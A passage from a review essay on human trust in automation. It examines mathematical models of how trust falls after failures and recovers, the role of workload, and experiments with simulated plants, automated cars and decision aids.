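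Li and colleagues' eye-tracking results are also hard to interpret. When a simulated car drove hesitantly, the average number of long fixations rose from 115 to 201, but the 13 drivers' reported trust did not fall significantly. When it drove aggressively, reported trust fell clearly, but the average rose only to 134. Li and colleagues suggest that the long fixations during hesitant driving may reflect reduced trust. But the hesitant car also made long stops and covered the same route slowly, so drivers may simply have had more time to stare.

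Rindfuss and colleagues varied the system's reliability and its style of communication, but not the task load. A signal that accompanied low trust in their experiment might accompany high workload when the task load is heavier, and the model would then wrongly indicate a loss of trust. Testing for this would require varying failures and task load separately and collecting ratings of both trust and workload.

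## Mathematical models of trust over time

Mathematical models of trust predict how far a failure lowers an operator's trust and how quickly that trust recovers. Most calculate trust at each step from earlier trust and what the automation has just done. To write this process as an equation, modellers must settle questions that a verbal theory can leave vague, such as whether the effect of a failure fades with time or only with new evidence. Few models include workload, and those that do rarely treat it as a direct influence on trust.

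### Lee and Moray's equation

Lee and Moray published an early and influential model in 1992. They fitted it to the trust ratings of people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with a faulty pump. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues write it as

$$T(t) = \phi_1 T(t-1) + A_1 P(t) + A_1\phi_2 P(t-1) + A_2 F(t) + A_2\phi_3 F(t-1) + a(t)$$

Here $T(t)$ is the operator's trust after trial $t$, and the first term carries over a share $\phi_1$ of their trust from the previous trial. $P$ is the plant's performance (its output relative to its input) and $F$ is the size of any fault, with $A_1$ and $A_2$ as their weights. $P$ and $F$ each appear twice because the previous trial's performance and fault can still affect trust, and $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ determine how much. The last term, $a(t)$, is random noise.

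Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the values that Lee and Moray estimated. With the products multiplied out and the noise omitted, the equation becomes

$$T(t) = 0.570\,T(t-1) + 0.062\,P(t) - 0.013\,P(t-1) - 0.740\,F(t) + 0.296\,F(t-1)$$

Trust ranges from 1 to 10 and performance from 0 to 100. The fault is coded from 1 (a pump that is off by 15%) to 4 (a pump that is off by 35%).

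Suppose the worst fault occurs on a single trial and performance holds steady. Trust immediately drops by 0.740 × 4, or about 3 points. On the next trial, 57% of that loss (1.7 points) carries over, but the term for the previous fault adds back 1.2 points, so trust is only half a point lower than it would have been without the fault. This term is positive because it corrects for the loss already included in earlier trust. If the pump keeps failing, the loss grows to about 4.1 points and stays there.

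A single fault therefore has little lasting effect in this equation. Raeth and Reising report Moray's explanation that trials before the previous one added only noise, so the equation's short memory came from the data. But each trial lasted six minutes, and every trial without a fault also gave people new evidence that the pump worked, so we can't tell from the fit whether trust recovered because time had passed or because people had seen the pump working again.

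The equation has no term for workload, but workload could still affect its predictions because the plant's output depends on the operator as well as the pumps. If a busy operator let performance drop by 20 points, predicted trust would fall by about 1.2 points even though the pumps worked as well as before.

### Reliance as trust minus self-confidence

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, modelled reliance as well as trust. Decision field theory is a psychological theory in which a preference between two options builds up over time. In Gao and Lee's version, the options are automatic and manual control. Leaving out the noise terms, the model is

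$$T(n) = (1-s)\,T(n-1) + s\,B_A(n)$$

$$SC(n) = (1-s)\,SC(n-1) + s\,B_M(n)$$

$$\text{preference for automation} = T(n) - SC(n)$$

$SC$ is self-confidence, $B_A$ is the operator's belief about what the automation can do, and $B_M$ is their belief about what they can do by hand. The number $s$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly trust and self-confidence move towards those beliefs. When $s$ is small, trust changes slowly.

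Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass describe a feedback loop in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*. The gap between an operator's trust in the automation and their self-confidence drives reliance. Reliance determines whether the automation or the operator performs the task next, and that performance feeds back into the operator's beliefs. An operator who has switched to manual control may see little of the automation, so their low trust could go uncorrected.

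Here is an invented example of how workload could change an operator's preference for automation in this model. The operator's trust is 0.70 and their self-confidence is 0.60, so their preference for automation is slight, at 0.10. Their other tasks then double, and they now rate their ability to do the job by hand at only 0.40. With $s = 0.5$, self-confidence drops to 0.50 and then 0.45. The preference for automation rises to 0.20 and then 0.25, while trust stays at 0.70.

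The model handles this case well because the operator doubts their own ability. It is less suited to an operator who is as confident as ever in their own ability but has a more urgent task. To include that operator, a modeller would have to define manual ability as what the person can do in the time available.

### Learned trust as an average of past trust

Akash, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic modeling of trust in human-machine interactions*, modelled trust in a sensor that detects obstacles. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues connect their model with Hoff and Bashir's layers, because it has a separate quantity for learned trust. The change in trust from one trial to the next is

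$$T(n+1) - T(n) = \alpha_e[E(n) - T(n)] + \alpha_c[C(n) - T(n)] + \alpha_b[B - T(n)]$$

Three things pull on trust: the present experience $E$, "cumulative trust" $C$, and a bias $B$ that reflects what the person expected of the interaction and stays constant during it. The three $\alpha$s are the strengths of the pulls. Cumulative trust is the learned part, and the rule for updating it is

$$C(n+1) = (1-\gamma)\,C(n) + \gamma\,T(n)$$

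This makes $C$ a weighted average of past trust in which older values count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, the latest value has a weight of 0.20, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that about 0.13.

Because the model averages past trust rather than past performance, a temporary effect of workload can lower learned trust even when the person has learned nothing about the sensor. Suppose a busy trial lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.70 for reasons unrelated to the sensor. With $\gamma = 0.2$, cumulative trust drops from 0.80 to 0.78, which slightly lowers trust on later, quieter trials. This may be realistic, since people can misremember a difficult shift as poor performance by the system. But if so, a drop in trust that outlasts a busy period is weaker evidence that the operator's view of the automation's performance has changed.

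Predicting people's next level of trust with the model also requires their current level, which Akash and colleagues obtained by asking them. In *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust During Human-Machine Interactions*, Reid, Hu and colleagues report an experiment with 581 people and a second with 333 people that added the effects of misses and false alarms. American participants were more sensitive to misses than Indian participants, so a single set of weights is unlikely to suit everyone.

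### Guo and Yang's Beta model

A different approach starts from what a rational person would conclude from a run of successes and failures. Suppose an operator doesn't know an alarm's reliability, $\theta$. The Beta distribution describes their uncertainty with two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, by giving each possible reliability a probability density proportional to

$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$$

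If the reliability is $\theta$, the chance of a success is $\theta$ and the chance of a failure is $1-\theta$. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by the chance of the observed outcome. A success multiplies it by $\theta$, which adds 1 to $\alpha$, and a failure multiplies it by $1-\theta$, which adds 1 to $\beta$. These updates represent the mental tally of caught and missed faults. The average of the distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

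Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, keep this arithmetic but let successes and failures count for different amounts. After task $i$,

$$\alpha_i = \begin{cases}\alpha_{i-1} + w^s & \text{after a success}\\ \alpha_{i-1} & \text{after a failure}\end{cases} \qquad \beta_i = \begin{cases}\beta_{i-1} & \text{after a success}\\ \beta_{i-1} + w^f & \text{after a failure}\end{cases}$$

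and predicted trust is

$$\hat{t}_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i+\beta_i}$$

(Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues misprint the rule for $\beta$, so that it rises after a success. In Guo and Yang's original it rises after a failure, as it must if failures are to lower trust.)

Let $D = \alpha + \beta$ before the task. A little algebra gives the size of each change:

$$\text{gain from a success} = \frac{w^s\beta}{D(D+w^s)} \qquad \text{loss from a failure} = \frac{w^f\alpha}{D(D+w^f)}$$

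Because $D$ grows with every task, both changes shrink as the operator gains experience, and trust stabilizes. For example, the first missed fault changes an operator's trust far more than the fiftieth does.

The formulas also show that a failure can change trust more than a success even when the two weights are equal. At a trust of 0.80, $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, so a failure changes trust about four times as much as a success. With $\alpha = 8$, $\beta = 2$ and both weights equal to 1, a failure lowers trust by 0.073 and a success raises it by 0.018. This is because a failure is more informative than a success when a system usually works. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) found that failures changed people's trust more than successes did, but this alone doesn't show that people overreact to failures. The weights are better evidence, and Guo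 and Yang found that $w^f$ was generally larger than $w^s$.

If the automation's reliability stays at $r$, predicted trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s + (1-r)\,w^f}$$

When successes and failures carry equal weight, trust settles at the system's reliability, $r$, and so is well calibrated. But if failures count three times as much as successes, trust in an alarm that is 90% reliable settles at 0.75. Assuming that trust ratings can be read as estimates of reliability, more experience would not close this gap.

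Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. They predicted each person's ratings using data from the other 38 and some of that person's own ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation. One reason may be that Lee and Moray's equation can predict ratings beyond the end of the scale. With no faults and perfect performance, the predictions of the fitted version above approach 11.4 out of a maximum of 10.

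The error was low partly because the model often received new ratings. It was 0.072 when the model had a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, but rose to 0.085 when it had only every 25th. The model fitted the participants Guo and Yang classed as "Bayesian decision makers" well, but it failed for "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low whatever the drones did. Guo and Yang also did not estimate an effect of workload. All participants controlled the drones with a joystick while checking for threats, so the weights may hold only for people who are about that busy.

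In the Beta model, final trust depends on the numbers of successes and failures but not on their order. In Lee and Moray's equation, order matters a great deal, because a fault ten trials ago has practically no effect. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, fitted models to data from 80 people who searched a grid alongside agents of varying ability. They concluded that order does affect trust and suggested that people may give recent performance extra weight. This counts against the plain Beta model, though it doesn't support a memory as short as Lee and Moray's. Wen and Mounir (2025), in *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety*, added forgetting and contextual cues to a Beta model, but they applied it to simulated drivers.

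### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator starts with $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 2$, so their trust in the pump alarm is 0.80. Each success adds 1 to $\alpha$, and each failure adds 3 to $\beta$. The alarm then misses a fault, which raises $\beta$ to 5 and lowers trust to 8/13, or about 0.62. Nine successes in a row raise it to 17/22, or about 0.77. If all ten faults had set off the alarm, trust would have reached 18/20, or 0.90.

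Now suppose that the operator is busy during the first five of those ten faults, and that being busy changes trust by a fixed amount for as long as it lasts:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} + c \times \text{load}$$

Load is 1 when the operator is busy and 0 otherwise. The table shows trust for $c = -0.10$, where workload lowers trust, and for $c = +0.10$, where workload raises it.

| Point in time | Load | No failure, no workload effect | Failure, no workload effect | Failure, workload lowers trust | Failure, workload raises trust |
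|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After fault 1 (missed in the last three columns) | 1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| After fault 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| After fault 6 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| After fault 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The last three columns converge as soon as the busy period ends, whether workload raised trust or lowered it. The failure still makes a difference of 0.13 after the tenth fault. The persistence test checks for this pattern, but the example is not evidence for it, because the equation assumes that the workload effect ends when the busy period does.

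With a small change to the assumptions, workload has a lasting effect on trust. Suppose the busy operator notices the missed fault but pays no attention to the four successes that follow it. Those successes add nothing to $\alpha$, and trust after the tenth fault is 13/18, or 0.72, instead of 0.77. If the operator is too busy to notice the missed fault but sees all nine successes, trust ends at 17/19, or 0.89. In both cases, workload changes learned trust by changing which events the operator learns from. A model that uses the alarm's actual record will mispredict these operators' trust, so researchers also need to know which events the operators noticed.

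### Models that include danger or workload

Raeth and Reising adapted Lee and Moray's research to predict what share of the work a combat pilot would hand to the aircraft's automation. In their model, this share is an output, and workload does not itself raise or lower trust. They added danger as an influence, calculated as the probability that the circumstances could cause injury or death multiplied by the probability that a hazardous event occurs. Danger limits how far trust can recover after a failure. They also replaced the previous trial with a weighted average of many past moments, in which recent events count more for an inexperienced pilot than for an experienced one.

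To predict the share of work that a pilot hands over, they used another equation by Lee and Moray, which depends mainly on the difference between trust and self-confidence. They set self-confidence to 100 minus danger, so 20 extra points of danger lower self-confidence by 20 points. For an experienced pilot, the difference has a weight of 0.80, so this drop directly raises the share given to the automation by 16 percentage points. Danger therefore limits the recovery of trust while encouraging reliance.

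The numbers have little support, however. Raeth and Reising ran the model on an imaginary three-hour mission, with no real pilots. They applied coefficients from six-minute trials to 12-second steps, a mismatch they acknowledge. The rule for self-confidence is also a guess. They say that danger may make some people more confident, an idea they got from an interview with a Hollywood stunt performer. Because they expect workload and danger to peak together, the mission could not have separated the effects of the two even with real pilots.

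*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) models trust and workload together. The model assumes that a person is always in one of two states of trust, low or high, and one of two states of workload. The person moves between states with probabilities that depend on the automation's latest recommendation, whether its previous recommendation was right, and how much information it displays. Because the states are hidden, the researchers infer trust from compliance and workload from response time.

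To estimate the probabilities, Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people who searched simulated buildings with advice from a robot that was right 70% of the time. The robot recommended light armour if it detected no gunmen and heavy armour if it did. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, plus another 20 if the person met a gunman. Searching in heavy armour always took 7 seconds.

Akash and colleagues assumed that, given the robot's action, trust and workload change independently, so the model can't show whether workload changes trust. They also assumed that trust affects only compliance and that workload affects only response time. These assumptions are practical because they greatly reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, a doctoral dissertation, does analyse interactions between trust and workload.

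The inferred trust is also hard to distinguish from compliance. In the fitted model, people with high trust follow the recommendation 97.9% of the time, and people with low trust reject it 99.7% of the time. When the robot recommended heavy armour, the chance of moving to or staying in high trust was above 91%, which Akash and colleagues describe as over-trust. But people lost only 4 seconds by wearing heavy armour when they didn't need it. Someone who distrusted the robot might still wear it to be safe, and an overloaded person might accept the advice to save effort. The model would classify both as having high trust.

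Hussein and colleagues describe a model by Clare in which trust affects workload. Operators with less trust in a team of unmanned vehicles intervene more often, which adds to their workload. A moderate number of interventions improves performance, but too many make it worse. Perceived performance then affects trust. The model predicted that lowering people's initial trust would improve results. In an experiment, lowering trust made no difference to performance overall, and people with lowered trust made more errors, perhaps because they were overloaded. Only frequent video gamers did better with lower trust. Clare's model shows why a correlation between low trust and high workload is hard to interpret, since either may cause the other.

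### The two-timescale proposal

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues propose adding up a slower part of trust, a faster part, and the environment:

$$Tr(t) = Tr_M(t) + Tr_S(t) + \text{Environment}$$

This looks like the right structure for separating learned from situational trust, and the worked example above has much the same form. The trouble is in the formulas they offer as examples. For the slower part they use

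$$Tr_M = \overline{RR} \times R \times p$$

$\overline{RR}$ is the average relative risk, which is the share of tasks that fail under automation divided by the share that fail under manual control. $R$ is the share of time the automation has been on, and $p$ is the share of all lost points that the team lost while using the automation. A higher $p$ means worse performance, so trust rises as the automation gets worse.

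In a hypothetical case, an operator uses automation for half of their tasks and half of the time. The automation fails on 10% of its tasks and the operator on 20% of theirs, so the relative risk is 0.5. If all failures are equally severe, $p$ is one third and $Tr_M$ is about 0.08. If the automation's failure rate then triples to 30%, the relative risk rises to 1.5, $p$ to 0.6, and $Tr_M$ to 0.45.

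Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues state this consequence themselves, so it isn't a misprint like the one in the Beta model. A charitable reading, that someone who keeps using bad automation must trust it a lot, fails for good automation. If the automation never fails, $\overline{RR}$ and $p$ are both zero, so $Tr_M$ is zero even for an operator who relies on the automation all the time.

The faster part has a similar problem, since it multiplies relative risk over a short interval by a measure of recent reliance. It has no term for workload, which would have to come under "Environment", for which the paper gives no formula.

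### A simulated team of people and robots

In an agent-based simulation, a computer simulates many individuals that each follow fixed rules. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams of five people and five robots over about 33 hours of work, running each scenario 50 times. Surprisingly, trust ended highest, at 73.23 out of 100, in the team with unreliable robots. Kalluri takes this as a warning that long contact with unreliable automation can inflate trust.

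The starting values suggest a simpler explanation:

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at the start | Trust at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.62 | +8.62 |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.20 | +18.20 |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.36 | +11.36 |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.23 | +3.23 |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.60 | +12.60 |

Kalluri set the initial trust of the team with unreliable robots at 70, and its trust rose less than any other team's. When Kalluri varied only reliability, more reliable robots produced higher trust.

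The high-workload team's trust finished slightly above the baseline, but this isn't good evidence that workload raises trust, even within the simulation. Besides doubling the number of initial tasks, Kalluri doubled the share of tasks that people and robots had to do together and reduced the robots' autonomy. Collaboration by itself raised trust in the simulation, so it may account for the whole difference.

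It is still odd that trust rose at all with robots that failed most of the time, because Kalluri had set failures to count 1.5 times as much as successes. Even at 30% reliability, total losses of trust were only about half of total gains. Kalluri attributes this to other ways trust could grow and recover, such as through the robots' messages to the people near them. Showing that a rule about single events need not determine the overall trend is a legitimate use of a simulation.

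A simulation cannot show how real operators behave. Its simulated people gain and lose trust by rules that Kalluri chose, so running it again only shows more precisely what those rules imply. Kalluri compared the results with a meta-analysis of experiments on people, and the simulated correlations fell within the published ranges for four of eight influences on trust. Workload was not among the eight. In the simulation, workload causes stress and stress makes people perform worse, but nobody has checked whether the resulting changes in trust resemble those of real operators whose workload increases.

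## Experiments that vary how often the automation fails

Most experiments on real operators have found that people trust automation less after it fails, and that their trust usually recovers once it works again. Results differ more on how long the effect of a failure lasts and on whether trust ends up matching the automation's failure rate. They depend a lot on how well people can see the automation's performance and on exactly what the researchers ask them.

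### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, participants ran a simulated plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. According to Yang and colleagues, participants completed 10 practice trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Pump faults began on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell steeply after each fault.

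*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) found that transient and continuous faults both affected trust over several trials. Lee and Moray's fitted equation matches this finding better for continuous faults, because the predicted effect of a single fault is mostly gone by the next trial.

In another of Lee's experiments, operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it. This could help trust recover, because an operator who watches a suspect pump will see it working again. Checking would also help them notice if the pump kept failing.

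A design with two episodes of failure can show how a fault affects trust but is a poor test of the effect of the failure rate. Both episodes also came after at least 25 trials, so the experiment provides no evidence about a system that is unreliable from the start.

### The cost of a single failure

In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, the automation failed many more times. The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures, chose the one they thought they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. The screen then showed whether the final choice was right, which also revealed whether the aid had been right. Finally, they rated their trust in the aid on a slider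 that the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

The table gives the average change in trust from one trial to the next. It omits two rare combinations, one in which people switched to an answer that neither they nor the aid had first chosen, and one in which they abandoned a correct answer that the aid supported.

| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Person's final answer | Change in trust |
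|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Yang and colleagues found that a failure lowered trust roughly three times as much as a success raised it. Earlier experiments had found a similar asymmetry with only one or two failures among many successes. In this experiment, the asymmetry held even when the aid failed on 12 of 40 trials.

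If three successes make up for one failure, trust should hold steady when the aid is right three times out of four, rise when it is right more often, and fall when it is right less often. This rough arithmetic agrees with an experiment by Yu and colleagues that Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) describe in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. Yu's participants began with perfect automation, then did blocks of trials at 90%, 80% and 70% reliability in random order. Their trust fell steadily at 70% but not at 80% or 90%. The break-even point surely differs between tasks, and each success or failure must change trust by less as trust approaches either end of the scale.

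The Beta model can be used to check whether this asymmetry is an overreaction. If successes and failures have equal weight, a failure should change trust by about 4.4 times as much as a success when trust is 82, the average after the last trial in the 90% group. At 57, the average in the 70% group, it should change trust by only 1.3 times as much. Yet Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's reliability on the size of the changes, which suggests that people in the 70% group gave failures more weight than successes. But the experiment had only 75 people in three groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

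The consequences of a failure also affected trust. When people had first answered correctly and the aid was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right. Yang and colleagues call this difference outcome bias, because the aid's advice was equally bad in both cases. But people ended up wrong only if they had dropped their own correct answer for the aid's, so they may have been reacting to having been misled. Those who kept their answer may also have been surer of it, and so less surprised to learn that the aid was wrong. The researchers couldn't assign people to follow or reject the advice, so they can't rule out either explanation.

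Trust also depended on how well people did without help. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the person's own answer had been wrong, but by only 1.2 when it had been right. Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect. The corresponding difference for failures (5.0 against 4.2) was in the expected direction, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.07). They conclude that trust and self-confidence are probably not independent. If so, a change in an operator's own performance could change their trust in an alarm even if its failure rate stays the same.

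### Reliability that rises or falls

Rittenberg and colleagues tested whether trust in an automated aid follows changes in its reliability. In their first experiment, 98 people judged online whether a briefly displayed image was mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because the split was only 51% to 49%. The aid recommended an answer before each image appeared. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose in equal steps from 50% (chance) to 100% for 53 people, and fell from 100% to 50% for the other 45. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary from block to block, but they never learned whether a particular answer was right.

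Trust fell in both groups. It started high and declined after a delay in the group whose aid got worse, but declined steadily in the group whose aid got better, even though that aid was perfect by the end.

The order of experience affected how trust changed. During the block with the perfect aid, trust rose slightly in the group that had this block first, but not in the group that had already done 250 trials with a worse aid. Trust averaged over the whole experiment did not differ significantly between the groups. Trust fell in both groups, so boredom or tiredness may have played some part over 300 nearly identical trials. A third group with constant reliability would have helped show how much.

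In the second experiment, 49 new participants used an aid that started at 70% reliability and was at 100% from the fourth block on. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that people who start with very unreliable automation may give up on it, and they advise designers not to introduce a system until it is reliable enough. This explanation fits poorly with the first block, in which people trusted the 70% aid less than the earlier participants had trusted the 50% aid. Unusually low initial trust therefore wasn't what kept trust from growing in the first experiment.

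The lack of feedback may explain more. Participants could judge the aid only by comparing its advice with what they thought they saw. If a person's own judgment is right with probability $p$, the aid is right with probability $r$, and their errors are independent, then the two agree with probability

$$pr + (1-p)(1-r)$$

With a 50% aid, the expected rate of agreement is 0.5 whatever the person's ability. With a perfect aid, it equals $p$, the person's own accuracy. Someone who sees the colours correctly 60% of the time would therefore agree with the 50% aid on 50% of trials and with the perfect aid on 60%. That improvement would be easy to miss, and the perfect aid would still seem wrong on 40% of trials. For someone who is right 90% of the time, agreement would rise from 50% to 90%. This may be why Rittenberg and colleagues found that reliability influenced trust more when people's self-confidence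 was higher, if the confident participants were also more accurate.

Missing feedback does not seem to be the whole explanation for why trust failed to follow reliability. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, used the same kind of images and the same rising and falling sequences with 80 people, but showed them the true answer after every trial. Trust hardly changed in either group, though it was higher throughout in the group that had started with the perfect aid. People's accuracy still rose and fell with the aid's reliability, so they evidently kept using its advice.

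Feedback was therefore not enough to calibrate trust, and first impressions seem to have lasted for hundreds of trials. But the evidence for the lasting difference is weaker than it looks. The reported test has 452 degrees of freedom, far more than a two-group comparison of 80 people allows. The analysis probably treated repeated ratings from the same person as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the result.

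### Malfunctions in an automated car

Trust recovered quickly in two driving-simulator experiments at Ulm University in Germany. In the first, 31 people supervised a car that drove and overtook by itself on a motorway while they played Tetris on a tablet. They rated their trust after each of seven manoeuvres on a shortened Jian checklist scored from 1 to 7. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned shortly before the fourth rating. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

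The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether an advance explanation would protect trust. Half of the participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the car's sensors and make it stop. This group also experienced a malfunction during practice. The others knew only that the car would go into a safe mode if something went wrong.

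| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after it | After the next manoeuvre | End of the automated drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Second experiment, malfunction without explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, malfunction with explanation | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

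(For the group without a malfunction, the figures come from the same points in the drive.)

In both experiments, an unexplained malfunction lowered trust by about half a point, and it returned to roughly its earlier level after one more manoeuvre. By the end of the drive, trust did not differ significantly between people who had experienced a malfunction and those who had not.

This recovery took the drivers one successful manoeuvre, fewer than a simple tally of successes and failures would predict. In the Beta model with equal weights, undoing one failure takes $T/(1-T)$ successes, where $T$ is the level of trust before the failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rating of 5.69 out of 7 is 0.78, so recovery would take between three and four successful manoeuvres, or more if failures counted for more than successes.

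Part of the drop in trust may have been a brief fright that wore off, which would make it situational. Or the malfunction may have partly reassured drivers, because they saw the car stop safely when it failed. That is consistent with the outcome bias in Yang's experiment, where people forgave errors that did no harm. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask for a rating after a break, before the car drives again. If trust has recovered by then, new successes can't be the reason.

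The explanation in advance seems to have prevented most of the temporary drop. Trust fell by 0.08 points in the group that received it and by 0.47 in the group that didn't. The explanation also didn't significantly reduce trust before the drive, so warning people about a weakness need not make them trust the automation less. However, the groups had only 12 and 11 people, and the researchers tested for a drop in each group separately instead of testing whether the two drops differed. The group that received the explanation also experienced an extra malfunction during practice, so either could have been responsible. Perhaps people who have already seen a car pull over safely aren't surprised when it does so again.

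Trust did not always recover in the first experiment, which also included two requests for the driver to take over. Trust dropped slightly after the first request and then recovered. After the second, near the end, it kept falling in both groups, to 5.50 among people who had experienced the malfunction and 5.02 among those who hadn't. Participants gave only one more rating, after the automation had taken control again, so it is unclear whether trust would have recovered with more driving.

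### Ratings of the latest video

Ayoub and colleagues found an even faster recovery in their study of "dynamic situational trust". Their 42 participants watched 30 short videos of an automated car in each of three sessions. The car failed in all of the first ten videos for half the participants and succeeded in all ten for the other half. In the remaining 20 videos, it failed once, four times or six times. Participants responded to the six statements of the Situational Trust Scale after the tenth video and each later one.

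After ten failures in a row, the average rating was between 1.6 and 1.8 out of 7, and one video later it was between 3.3 and 3.9. An isolated failure later in the session lowered the ratings sharply, and the next success raised them again. Across the last 20 videos, ratings depended on how often the car failed, but not significantly on whether the first ten videos had shown successes or failures.

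This result fits poorly with the two-part account of trust for two reasons. The researchers describe the ratings as situational trust, but the car's success or failure changed them, and most accounts assign that influence to dynamic learned trust. And if failures change learned trust, ten in a row should have a lasting effect, but here the effect had apparently gone within a few videos.

However, the ratings may not measure what participants had learned about the car, because most of the statements ask how well it handled the situation just shown. Someone who has watched the car avoid a broken-down truck can agree that it reacted appropriately while still expecting it to hit the next one. The ratings could therefore rise and fall with each situation without participants changing their overall opinion of the car.

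Two further results support this reading. The first ten videos did affect responses to the statement that asks directly about trust, although the evidence was marginal (p = 0.045, for one of six statements tested). They also affected participants' decisions about whether to take over, which were made before seeing the outcome. People who had started with ten successes made decisions that matched what the car could handle more often than people who had started with ten failures, and they changed their minds less often after seeing the outcome. Both groups faced the same failure rates after the first ten videos, so those rates can't explain the difference.

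The timing of the questions probably matters. When people decide whether to take over, they have to predict what the car will do, using only the scene and what they have learned. By the time they fill in the questionnaire, they have seen what happened. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that the decisions could reflect learned trust. If so, the first ten videos did have a lasting effect, but mainly on people's expectations. However, participants only watched videos, and real crashes would presumably have a more lasting effect.

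### Early and late failures

Sanchez (2006), in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, pointed out that most research had focused on how often automation errs and had almost ignored when it errs. An early failure might affect trust more because people have little other evidence about the system, but a late failure might affect it more because it is fresher in memory when people are asked about their trust.

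Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, modelled people supervising autonomous ships. In their simulation, an early fault damaged trust more than a later one of the same size. They also ran an experiment with 30 people, whose trust and perceptions of reliability fell significantly after a malfunction, but this doesn't show that early faults do more damage.

In the Beta model, an early failure lowers trust more at the time than a late one does, but it doesn't leave people with less trust at the end of the session. Suppose two operators both start with $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 2$, and each success adds 1 to $\alpha$ and each failure adds 1 to $\beta$. One sees the alarm fail and then succeed ten times, while the other sees ten successes and then the failure. The early failure lowers trust by 0.07 and the late one by 0.04, but both operators finish at 18/21,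 or about 0.86. A model that gives more weight to recent events would leave the second operator with less trust.

Studies of real people give some evidence that first impressions affect trust in automation. Schwarz, Gaspar and Brown (2019), in *The effect of reliability on drivers’ trust and behavior in conditional automation*, had 20 people drive a simulator twice. In one drive, the automation handled most events by itself. In the other, it asked the driver to take over each time. Some people had the more reliable automation first and others had it second. Trust formed during the first drive affected behaviour in the second. According to Ayoub and colleagues, people who had no takeover requests in the first drive did not lose trust when they received them in the second.

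The carry-over was strongest among older drivers, especially older women. The study had only 20 drivers, so those subgroups must have been very small, and the difference between them may be due to chance.

People may form an early opinion of a system and still react to what it has just done. Participants in Holland and Neyedli's experiment, where trust differed according to the first block, rated the automated system in general. Participants who watched the driving videos, where ratings followed the latest event, rated how the car had handled a particular situation. The difference in wording might explain much of the apparent conflict, though the tasks and participants differed too.

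### Misses and false alarms

A failure rate also leaves out what kinds of errors a system makes. Suppose two pump alarms each make 100 checks, and a fault is present in 10 of them. The first alarm misses four of the faults but gives no false alarms. The second catches all ten but gives four false alarms. Both have a failure rate of 4%, but they give the operator different reasons for caution.

| | Alarm with four misses | Alarm with four false alarms |
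|---|---|---|
| Times it sounds | 6 | 14 |
| Chance of a fault when it sounds | 100% | 71% |
| Times it stays silent | 94 | 86 |
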